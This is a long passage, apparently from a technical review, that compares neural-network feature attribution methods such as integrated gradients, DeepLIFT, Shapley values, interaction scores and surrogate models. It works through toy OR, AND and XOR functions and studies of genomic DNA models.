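Let z be the number that enters the ReLU, z₀ its value at the baseline, and r(z) = max(0, z). The rule first adds up all the weighted changes that push z up, which gives Δz⁺, and all those that push it down, which gives Δz⁻. It then divides the change in the ReLU's output h between the two groups:

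Δh⁺ = ½ [r(z₀ + Δz⁺) − r(z₀)] + ½ [r(z₀ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − r(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ = ½ [r(z₀ + Δz⁻) − r(z₀)] + ½ [r(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − r(z₀ + Δz⁺)]

Each line averages a group's effect when it is added first and when it is added second, so these are the Shapley values of the two groups. The multiplier is Δh⁺/Δz⁺ for upward changes and Δh⁻/Δz⁻ for downward changes. In deeper networks, the rule assigns an earlier unit to a group by the sign of its total weighted change. If that total is zero, the rule splits the unit's weight equally between the groups, so that rises and falls that cancel each other still receive credit.

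Now write the maximum as x₂ + r(x₁ − x₂) and take the input (1, 0.9) again. Here z = x₁ − x₂, which is 0 at the baseline. The change in x₁ pushes z up by 1, and the change in x₂ pushes it down by 0.9, so

Δh⁺ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0.1 − 0) = 0.55

Δh⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0.1 − 1) = −0.45

x₁ reaches the output only through the ReLU and gets 0.55. x₂ contributes 0.9 directly and −0.45 through the ReLU, a total of 0.45. These are the Shapley values. The Rescale rule's single multiplier would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, which gives 1 and 0, like integrated gradients. For the minimum, Shrikumar and colleagues show that RevealCancel gives half of the output to each input.

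They also found this kind of error in a trained network. Some of their simulated DNA sequences contained motifs for GATA1, another transcription factor, as well as for TAL1. One of the network's tasks was an AND: detecting sequences with both motifs. On this task, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less even though both motifs were present, while RevealCancel never did. The data were simulated, and the testers had designed RevealCancel themselves, but the misses by integrated gradients are what we would expect from the calculation for the minimum.

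RevealCancel can also add noise. Suppose a ReLU fires only when its input rises by more than 1, so h = max(0, z − 1). One change raises z by 1.2 and another lowers it by 0.6. The total is 0.6, so the ReLU stays off, and the Rescale rule gives both changes zero. But the upward change would have produced 0.2 on its own, so RevealCancel scores the two changes at 0.1 and −0.1. When a motif detector in a DNA network doesn't fire, its input often contains only a few letters that resemble the motif by chance, and these scores would then be meaningless.

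Shrikumar and colleagues reduced this noise on the DNA task by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which act as motif detectors, and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer after them. On handwritten digits, the results got worse when they replaced RevealCancel with Rescale in any of the layers they tried. A user with a new network has no simple way to know which combination is best.

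RevealCancel also separates changes only when they push a unit's input in opposite directions. In the original OR network, x₁ and x₂ push the ReLU's input the same way, so at (1, 3) RevealCancel still assigns 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each.

With more than two features, the result can again depend on how the network is wired. If a network finds the maximum of three equal inputs by comparing x₁ with x₂ and then comparing their maximum with x₃, RevealCancel gives ¼, ¼ and ½, whereas the Shapley value gives ⅓ to each. Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection to Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. On x₁x₂x₃ it also gives ¼, ¼ and ½, and the feature multiplied in last gets the ½.

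Shrikumar and colleagues leave open the question of how to improve on gradients for passing credit through a maximum, as in max pooling. Their simulated TAL1 network used average pooling, so the good results there don't show how DeepLIFT performs with max pooling.

### XOR, where rises and falls cancel

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two features is present. One formula for it is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two binding sites might work like this if a protein bound at either site alone activates a gene, but proteins at both sites block each other.

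Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each feature is 1 − 2α. It is positive in the first half and negative in the second, and it averages 0, so integrated gradients gives both features zero. But removing either one from (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, so single ablation gives each a score of −1. The Shapley value averages this −1 with the +1 from adding the feature to the baseline, so it is also 0.

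Each method's scores are correct by its own rules. The output is the same at the input and the baseline, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0, and symmetry requires them to be equal. Any method with both properties must therefore give both features 0. This is defensible as a division of credit, because there is no change in output to divide. But an unconnected feature such as x₃ would also get 0. Integrated gradients can distinguish x₃ from the redundant features of an OR. It can't distinguish x₃ from the features of this XOR, but ablation can.

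A user can catch the cancellation by looking at the gradients before averaging them. The average of their absolute values, |1 − 2α|, is ½ for each feature, while for x₃ it would be 0. Another hint is that the output rises to ½ at the midpoint of the line and falls back to 0. A user can also change the baseline to (1, 0). The output then drops from 1 to 0 on the way to (1, 1), and x₂ gets −1.

A second formula for XOR is max(x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁), the distance between the two inputs. It agrees with the first whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, but its attributions can be large and unstable:

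| Input | Output of the distance formula | Its attributions | Attributions for x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 1, −0.9 | 0.1, 0 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.1 | −0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

In the distance formula, changing each input by 0.1 reverses the signs of both attributions while the output stays the same. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions, including this one, whose attributions can change with the input at an unlimited rate, and another class for which the rate is limited. Running the attribution again on slightly altered inputs will often reveal the problem.

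### Hard thresholds

Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, where it doesn't exist, so integrated gradients gives 0 to both features at (1, 1), although the output rises from 0 to 1. Completeness fails here because its proof requires a continuous function. Networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling are continuous, but decision trees are step functions.

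Unlike the failures above, this one is easy to detect. The scores' total is 1 too low, however many steps the user takes. The steep sigmoid in the discussion of step counts also produced a gap, but that gap was a sampling error and closed with enough steps.

Replacing the step with a steep sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 restores credit to both features. However steep the sigmoid is, its exact attributions at (1, 1) are equal and add up to the change in output. They drop to zero only for an actual step. With a steep sigmoid, each feature gets about ½ at (1, 1), and the two get about 0.25 and 0.75 at (1, 3).

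DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores without smoothing, because it uses the total changes instead of the slope. The Shapley value also works, because it uses only the model's outputs.

An even simpler solution is often to explain the model's probability instead of the label "bound", which comes from applying a hard threshold to that probability. This doesn't help if the steps are inside the network, for example because it rounds its internal values.

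### Paths through inputs that don't exist

The straight line from the baseline to a DNA sequence passes through inputs that don't represent any real sequence. Suppose a position holds an A and the baseline has the background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T. Halfway along the line, that position contains 0.65 of an A, 0.1 of a C, 0.1 of a G and 0.15 of a T. The network was never trained on such mixtures, but integrated gradients depends on the network's gradients at these points.

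Text has the same difficulty. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and Sundararajan and colleagues use all zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero comes to represent unimportance.

A calculation shows how much could go wrong. Take the smooth OR model and add a term:

y = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 1.5·x₁x₂(x₁ − x₂)

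The extra term is zero whenever each input is 0 or 1, so this model agrees with OR on every sequence in which each motif is either present or absent. The term is also zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ equals x₂ there, so a plot of the output along that line would look the same as the ordinary OR model's. But the gradients differ, because at (α, α) the extra term adds 1.5α² to the gradient for x₁ and subtracts 1.5α² from the gradient for x₂. The average of 1.5α² along the line is ½, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, and these scores still pass the completeness check.

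The Shapley values remain ½ and ½ because they use only the four combinations of present and absent motifs. For DNA, methods that replace whole motifs with other letters have an advantage because all their inputs are complete sequences. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the straight-line path has the advantage for images, because with a black baseline it passes only through darker versions of the same picture.

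There is no evidence that trained networks often contain a term like the one above, which was chosen to make path attribution fail. Applied to Phuycharoen and colleagues' networks, path attribution located HOXA2 sites using paths through fractional letters, so the gradients along those paths carried useful information. Still, a researcher who plans to rely on how the method splits credit between two motifs can compare that split with the model's outputs on complete sequences, which takes little computation.

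### The impossibility theorem

Each of these failures involves a particular function, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on what users can infer from any complete and linear method, whichever path or baseline it uses. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, or minus the average output over the baselines if there are several. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would receive alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value, have both properties.

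The theorem is about questions of how the output changes when a feature changes a little. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. A hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a network's output. Three models, each with one feature, show why an attribution may not answer such questions. In each model, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the question is how the output changes between 0.9 and 1.1.

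| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(11x/9, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| max(x, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | Output rises |

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so every complete method gives these scores. The first two models have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. The first and third behave identically between 0.9 and 1.1 but have very different attributions. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which is far from that region, and the model's output can vary in any way between the two.

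Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both. So a person who sees only the attribution can't tell which behaviour the model has.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside the range of changes in question. A baseline of zero or a black image usually does. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values.
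- The set of possible models is rich enough to include any model that has the behaviour in question near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. A set that contains only linear models would not qualify.

The theorem doesn't directly cover whole motifs, because its first assumption excludes features that are only ever present or absent. The XOR calculation supports a similar conclusion for motifs, since both features get an attribution of 0 and we can't tell from this whether the model uses them.

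"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning in the theorem. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether a model's output falls or rises with a feature. The rule's *specificity* is the probability that it correctly answers "falls" for the worst model whose output falls, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it correctly answers "rises" for the worst model whose output rises. A coin toss has 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to exactly 1 for any rule that ignores the model. By the theorem, they can't add up to more than 1 for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution.

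The worst case covers every model in the set, including ones that training would never produce, so the theorem doesn't mean that attributions are wrong half the time on ordinary models. It applies to integrated gradients and SHAP because they satisfy both completeness and linearity. It therefore doesn't show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey describe it. The plain gradient is not complete, but it reliably answers the question for small enough changes.

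Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to expect path attribution to fail outside the worst case too. One is a calculation for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 does not match the direction of the model's response between a quarter and half of the time.

The other reason is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets. Ten networks were trained on each dataset, and their attributions were used to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output reacted much to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

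The poor result on the first task probably comes partly from reading a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, which can be negative. In the model y = x, with the mean of 0 as the baseline, an input of −1 gets a score of −1, although raising x raises y. Dividing the score by the distance would avoid this error. The error may help explain why a baseline of zero, the mean of the rescaled data, generally did worse than a baseline with every feature at its minimum, which no feature can fall below. The integral was also approximated with only 20 steps, which can be too few.

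Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. The XOR model shows why that inference isn't safe, and the theorem shows that it can fail even for small changes to a single feature.

For a definite task, they recommend running the model repeatedly on the inputs the task is about, which requires no baseline or path. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the task is to find out whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. Any change that large must begin at least 0.01 before it reaches its full size, so five evenly spaced runs can't miss it.

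The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits on the rate and size of the changes, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that react to the watermark, without any false alarms. They describe this brute-force test as a starting point and expect more efficient tests for models with more structure. For two motifs that are each either present or absent, testing every combination takes four runs.

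## Telling OR from AND and from a plain sum

Running a model on all four combinations of two motifs also shows how the motifs combine, which path attribution does not. If path attribution gives each motif a score of 0.5, either motif might be enough on its own, the model might need both, or each might contribute half of the output regardless of the other.

The following models represent these possibilities. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

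- OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- AND: x₁x₂
- Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2

The output rises from 0 to 1 in every case. At the point (α, α), the gradient for x₁ is α in the AND and ½ in the average. The mean of each gradient over the line is ½, the same as for the OR.

| Score | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single ablation, each feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
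| Insertion test, each feature | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The *insertion test* adds one feature to the baseline and records how much the output rises. The *interaction* is the effect of both features together minus the sum of their separate effects from the baseline:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For the OR, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

For two features, the Shapley value is the mean of the ablation and insertion scores. It is also 0.5 in every column, so it can't be used alone to tell the columns apart. The interaction is exactly the ablation score minus the insertion score, so a researcher who reports it with the Shapley value keeps all the information in the two tests.

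Partial redundancy gives a value in between. If either motif alone raises the output from 0 to 0.9 and both together raise it to 1, the interaction is −0.8.

The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when the features lower the output, because redundant features then interact positively. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) studied a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They found that negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively, because each matters less when the others are present. If either of two adjectives lowers a score from 0 to −1 and both together also lower it to −1, the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. The interaction between redundant features therefore has the opposite sign to their insertion scores. Two redundant upstream start codons that each repress translation would also interact positively.

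### Testing a list of candidates

For a sequence with many possible motifs, these tests can follow an attribution:

1. Run a path method and list the features with clearly nonzero scores. The cutoff should be low, because redundant copies share their credit.
2. Remove each candidate alone from the input.
3. Insert each candidate alone into the baseline.
4. Remove groups of candidates together.

If a candidate feature has a low ablation score and a high insertion score, other features can replace it, as in an OR, whereas a high ablation score with a low insertion score means that its effect depends on other features, as in an AND. If the two scores are similar and clearly above zero, the feature's effect is probably close to additive, although OR and AND effects can also offset each other and produce similar scores.

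Both scores can be zero for a feature that matters. This happens when the output needs any two of three features and all three are present. Any symmetric and complete attribution then gives each feature ⅓, and removing any two lowers the output to 0. A candidate that has a clear attribution score but fails both single tests is therefore worth taking to step 4.

The cost of group removal rises quickly with the size of the groups:

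| Test on 20 candidates | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Remove each alone | 20 |
| Insert each alone | 20 |
| Remove every pair | 190 |
| Remove every group of three | 1,140 |
| Test every combination | 1,048,576 |

For DNA, averaging over several shuffled backgrounds multiplies these numbers. Inserting 20 candidates into 20 shuffles each takes 400 runs.

If three features are each sufficient, removing any two has no effect, but inserting each one alone raises the output to 1, so three runs are enough to identify them all. With a three-part AND, removing features one at a time identifies all three, while inserting them one at a time identifies none. It therefore makes sense to do both single-feature tests before doing 190 runs on pairs.

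The pair removals are more useful when the researcher compares each one with the two single removals. *ReFeaFi* describes a model of the DNA elements that start transcription and a "pair dependency map" for its input. Each entry in the map is the change from removing two letters together minus the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. With only two features, this is the interaction, apart from a possible change of sign. Negative entries typically mark two positions in the same motif. That relation is AND-like, so the map's sign convention appears to be the reverse of the one in the table above. With more than two features, the map measures how a pair interacts while all the other features are present, so it would contain only zeros for the three-way OR.

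You can find a redundant group in fewer runs by removing candidates in order of attribution score, highest first, without putting any back. If k equal features are each sufficient and nothing else has a higher score, the output collapses at the kth removal. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 runs. Attribution suits this search because it ranks the redundant features together near the top, whereas ablating each feature alone would rank them at the bottom.

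### Enhancers in a large DNA model

Toneyan and Koo (2023), in *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, ran tests of this kind on Enformer, which predicts gene activity from almost 400,000 letters of DNA. They divided the DNA around each gene's starting point into tiles of 5,000 letters. To test whether a tile was necessary, they shuffled only its letters. To test whether it was sufficient, they placed it in a completely shuffled sequence, along with the tile containing the gene's start. The baseline must include the start because an enhancer needs a gene to act on.

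Single enhancer tiles often had little effect when inserted alone, so Enformer seems to need several enhancers for most genes that depend on distant DNA. Some tiles had a larger effect in shuffled DNA than in their original sequence. Toneyan and Koo suggest that the other elements in the original sequence competed with them.

They then searched for groups of tiles by shuffling one more tile in each round, choosing the one that lowered the prediction most given those already shuffled. With 39 tiles per gene, five rounds take 39 + 38 + 37 + 36 + 35 = 185 comparisons, while testing every group of five would take 575,757. On average, shuffling the five chosen tiles removed more than 80% of the predicted activity.

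To see how the enhancers combined, Toneyan and Koo compared the effect of each growing group with the sum of its tiles' separate effects. For the 152 sequences in which distant DNA raised the gene's activity, the average looked additive. But that average concealed different kinds of sequences:

| Pattern | Sequences | Group effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 59 | Larger |
| Cooperative | 28 | Smaller |
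| Additive | 65 | About the same |

Redundancy was common in this sample, occurring in 39% of the sequences. The average interaction was close to zero partly because redundant and cooperative sequences cancelled out, so researchers should classify each sequence before averaging.

As a further check, Toneyan and Koo added more and more enhancers to shuffled DNA. Enformer's predictions levelled off at different heights for different genes, as they would in an OR-like model. They conclude that silencing one region at a time, or in some cases two, in laboratory experiments would not fully reveal how regulatory elements depend on each other. They also warn that Enformer may be wrong about the biology, and that heavily shuffled sequences may be too unlike its training data for reliable predictions.

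When two tiles are perfectly redundant, removing either one alone doesn't lower the prediction, so a greedy search may remove several irrelevant tiles before it happens to remove one of the pair. In practice, redundancy is often partial, which leaves small differences in the prediction to guide the search. Restoring the removed tiles one at a time afterwards would show which ones didn't matter.

### Interaction scores from gradients

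Some methods calculate interactions from gradients or attributions instead of removing every pair. Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients twice, in a method they call *integrated Hessians*. The credit for x₁ is itself a function of the inputs. For the OR model, it is x₁ − x₁x₂/2, which equals ½ at (1, 1). Applying integrated gradients to this function gives the part of x₁'s credit that is due to x₂:

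Γ₁₂ = (x₁ − x₁′)(x₂ − x₂′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is the rate at which the gradient for x₁ changes as x₂ rises. In the OR model it is −1 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ is −¼. Subtracting Γ₁₂ from x₁'s credit of ½ gives its *main effect*, ½ − (−¼) = ¾. The two main effects and the two interaction entries, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, add up to ¾ + ¾ − ¼ − ¼ = 1, the full change in output.

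For the AND, all four entries are ¼, so each feature has a main effect of ¼ even though neither changes the output alone. Main effects from integrated Hessians therefore can't replace insertion scores.

ReLU networks need an extra step because they are piecewise linear. The second derivative of min(1, x₁ + x₂), for example, is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would give zero for this OR, just as it does for the average. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the *softplus* function, (1/s)·log(1 + e^(sz)), which rounds off the corner and approaches the ReLU as the sharpness s increases. (They print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the function fall as z rises.) This doesn't require retraining the network. With a sharp softplus, the interaction entry is about −0.17. The other OR model's entry is −0.25, even though the two models agree whenever features are fully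 present or absent, so the sign is more informative than the exact size. A sharper softplus also needs more integration steps, and the bound that Janizek and colleagues prove for a one-layer network grows with the square of s.

Second derivatives can be computed at the input alone, without a path, but at a saturated input they are zero, like the gradient.

*Deep feature interaction maps* measure how removing one feature changes another's attribution. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) describe them in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. They score a target feature, mutate a source feature, score the target again, and subtract the new score from the old one. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, removing x₁ from the OR raises the score of x₂ from ½ to 1, so the result is −½. Removing x₁ from the AND lowers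 the score of x₂ from ½ to 0, so the result is +½.

| Interaction score | OR | AND | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the four combinations | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians, each entry | −¼ | +¼ | 0 | −½ |
| Deep feature interaction map | −½ | +½ | 0 | −1 |

The XOR here is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Integrated gradients gave both its features zero, the same as an unconnected feature, but every interaction score distinguishes them from an unconnected feature. A negative interaction alone doesn't distinguish XOR from OR, but single ablation does, because removing one feature changes the output of the XOR but not of the OR.

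An interaction map needs one attribution for the original input and one for each source feature, so 20 candidates take 21 attributions, compared with 190 pair removals. It also detects the three-way OR that pair removal misses. Removing one of the three features raises the attribution of each of the others from ⅓ to ½, which gives an interaction score of −⅙. But the signal weakens as copies are added. With ten copies, removing one raises each remaining attribution only from 1/10 to 1/9, a difference of about 0.01.

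The map's result depends on the attribution method used to build it. Greenside and colleagues tried DeepLIFT and gradients. In the capped OR at (2, 2), the gradient for x₂ is zero before and after the removal of x₁, so a gradient map shows no interaction, while DeepLIFT again gives −½. The DeepLIFT map is also asymmetric when the features have unequal strengths. At (1, 3), removing x₂ raises the attribution of x₁ from 0.25 to 1, but removing x₁ raises that of x₂ only from 0.75 to 1.

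Greenside and colleagues tested the maps on simulated DNA in which the network had to detect an AND of two different motifs. They also found an AND-like interaction in a network trained with real binding data, where mutating a GATA1 motif lowered the score of nearby TAL1 motifs, most strongly within 20 letters. They sometimes used the absolute value of the score, which is enough to find interacting features but removes the sign that distinguishes OR from AND.

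### Learned masks

Other methods return a set of features instead of a number for each pair. The Scrambler of Linder and colleagues learns a *mask* of importance scores, one for each position in a sequence. High-scoring positions keep their letters, while low-scoring positions get random letters from a background distribution. The mask can be trained to keep as little of the sequence as possible while preserving the prediction (an *inclusion* mask), or to randomise as little as possible while destroying it (an *occlusion* mask).

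On an OR, the inclusion mask has to keep only one feature to preserve the output, since either is enough, but the occlusion mask has to remove both to destroy it. On an AND, the inclusion mask has to keep both features and the occlusion mask has to remove only one. When the output is the average of the two features, both masks should need both features, since one feature accounts for only half of the output. The sizes of the two masks together therefore show how the features combine. For k features that are each sufficient, the inclusion mask has size 1 and the occlusion mask has size k.

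As with the human variant rs1160558441, a stronger penalty on large sets makes the inclusion mask leave out redundant features. In a sequence with several overlapping reading frames, the mask marked only one. To find the others, Linder and colleagues train the Scrambler with randomly chosen positions excluded, so that a user can later exclude a codon it has already identified. With that codon excluded, the Scrambler identified the alternatives. This is a more systematic version of removing one feature and recomputing the scores of the rest.

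Occlusion masks are good at finding whole groups, but they can also exploit weaknesses in the model. On a network that predicts where a cell cuts and finishes an RNA, the occlusion Scrambler destroyed predictions most effectively by changing scattered T's instead of known binding motifs. Forcing the mask to select neighbouring letters together disrupted the predictions less. The letters that destroy a prediction may therefore not form a feature a biologist would recognise.

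### Simpler models fitted to many mutated sequences

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a particular input. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) presents SQUID, a method for fitting surrogates to genomic neural networks. SQUID generates 100,000 variants of one DNA sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. It then runs the network on all of them and fits a surrogate to the predictions. The surrogate can include one term for each letter at each position and one for each pair of letters at different positions.

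Unlike pair removal, changing many letters at once can disable more than two sites together. Seitz and colleagues studied binding sites for the transcription factor AP-1, where changing any of the six most selective letters typically disables the site. At a 10% mutation rate, this happens to a given site in 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the variants. In a sequence with three sites, about 10% of the variants therefore lose all three. With ten sites, only about 50 of the 100,000 variants would lose them all.

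When two motifs combine as an OR, a surrogate made only of single and pair terms has a pair term of −1 for them, which equals their interaction. But SQUID can also pass the sum of its terms through a flexible curve, and the curve can account for the redundancy. If the sum is x₁ + x₂ and the curve rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the surrogate fits the OR perfectly with a pair term of zero.

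Both descriptions are valid, as with the choice between probability and log-odds. In the earlier network, with log-odds of −4 + 8x₁ + 8x₂, the probability was OR-like. If the log-odds are −12 + 8x₁ + 8x₂, the probability is AND-like, because it is 0.018 with one motif and 0.982 with both. On the log-odds scale, both models are plain sums. Anyone claiming that two features are redundant therefore needs to state the scale.

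Seitz and colleagues found that the curve greatly changed the pair terms. They fitted surrogates with a curve to 50 genomic sequences, each with two nearby AP-1 sites, and averaged the results. The pair terms were strongly positive within a site, where one harmful mutation makes a second irrelevant. They were strongly negative between sites, which indicates some redundancy beyond what the curve had already explained. In one sequence with three sites, the surrogate with a curve gave some pairs positive terms and others negative terms. Without the curve, every pair had a positive term of similar size, because disabling one site had already removed much of the activity and the pair terms had to account for that general pattern.

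The method takes a lot of computation for long sequences. A stretch of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 16 combinations of letters, which makes 79,200 pair terms. Seitz and colleagues had difficulty fitting pair terms to sequences much longer than this. They recommend SQUID for close study of particular sequences. It needs only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

In 2025, the same Cold Spring Harbor group described SEAM, a method that keeps the library of variants but replaces the surrogate with clustering. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, compute an attribution for every variant and group variants with similar attributions. For an ideal OR, this should produce four clusters:

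| Motifs intact in the cluster | Attributions | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Left only | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 |

Comparing the clusters' predicted outputs gives the interaction, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. But the clusters depend on the attribution method. Single ablation would score both motifs at zero whether both are intact or neither is, which would make those clusters harder to tell apart. SEAM uses a version of DeepLIFT by default. The paper acknowledges that SEAM inherits its attributions' assumption of additivity and can overlook more complex dependencies. Comparing the clusters' outputs reduces this problem for pairs, but only if the attributions separate the right clusters.

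### Necessity and sufficiency in one score

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, combine necessity and sufficiency into a single score. They apply these terms to changing a feature rather than to the feature itself. If changing x₁ is *sufficient* to alter the prediction, then x₁ is *necessary* for that prediction in the sense used for the TAL1 motifs.

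Their method, FANS, starts by collecting inputs from the data that resemble the one under study in the feature of interest but may differ elsewhere. It then performs a test in two stages:

- For necessity, it selects inputs whose prediction changes when it perturbs the feature. It then goes back to the same inputs, perturbs the other features instead, and counts how often the prediction stays the same.
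- For sufficiency, it selects inputs whose prediction stays the same when it perturbs the other features. It then perturbs the feature of interest instead and counts how often the prediction changes.

The final score is the sum of the two proportions, each weighted by the probability of the situation that the test starts from.

On an OR, the result depends on which inputs the method collects. If every collected sequence contains both TAL1 motifs, perturbing the left one never changes the prediction, so its score is zero, as with single ablation. If some sequences lack the right motif, the left one matters in those sequences and receives a positive score. An unconnected feature still gets zero. Chen and colleagues motivate their method with a similar example, in which removing either a used or an unused feature leaves the prediction unchanged, and the difference appears only on nearby inputs.

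The score therefore reflects the data as well as the model, as it does with paths that follow the data. An insertion test doesn't depend on which combinations occur in the data, because it creates them. A single score also doesn't identify the type of combination, because a feature in an AND can have a positive score too. Separate ablation and insertion scores are more informative about the type.

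## Testing attributions on inputs with known answers

A surprising attribution score on a trained network means either that the method has failed or that the network has learned something unexpected, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they know beforehand which features matter. The simplest approach is to plant features in artificial data and train a network to find them, but the network may not use the planted features as intended. Later tests reduce this doubt by generating the features from the network itself, or by setting all of its weights by hand.

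### TAL1 and GATA1 in simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on random 200-letter DNA sequences with up to three copies each of the TAL1 and GATA1 motifs inserted. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only TAL1, a quarter only GATA1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether TAL1 was present, whether GATA1 was present, and whether both were.

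The first two tasks are ORs, because one copy of a motif is enough for a "yes". But the researchers counted missed TAL1 matches on the third task, which is an AND. On that task, RevealCancel missed none, while integrated gradients, gradient times input and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one.

Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input also had no misses on the AND task, but it gave TAL1 positive scores on the task where only GATA1 mattered. A method that credits every motif can't miss one, so the AND result is weak evidence that this method can tell relevant motifs from irrelevant ones.

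The evidence that repeated motifs share credit is less formal. It comes from the tiers in DeepLIFT's scores, and the network's average pooling probably helped. The comparison covered only methods that work backwards from the output, so it didn't measure how often single ablation misses a repeated motif.

Shrikumar and colleagues found little sign of saturation on handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They removed those pixels and measured the change in log-odds on 1,000 images. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. If saturation had been common, many important pixels would have had gradients near zero, and gradient times input should have done clearly worse.

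### Two patches, either of them enough

To test redundancy directly, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, started with a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and an image of random noise. They adjusted the pixels in two patches of the image until the network scored a chosen class the same with either patch alone as with both. Because the features come from the network's own responses, there is much less doubt about whether the network uses them.

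For each method, they added up the scores within each of the two patches and computed the correlation between the two totals across many images. A method that credits only one patch should have a low correlation.

A second test used one relevant patch and one irrelevant patch. The researchers designed the irrelevant patch to look like a different class to the network, but to leave the score of the class in question unchanged whether or not the relevant patch was there. They averaged the results over 1,000 images.

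| Method | Correlation between redundant patches | Credit to irrelevant patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | −0.68 | 0.05 |
| GradCAM++ | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| IBA | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| FullGrad | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| GradCAM | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(Khakzar and colleagues describe the last column as the irrelevant patch's share of all the credit. But FullGrad, which they think treats every feature as important, scores 1.00, so the numbers look more like a comparison with the relevant patch.)

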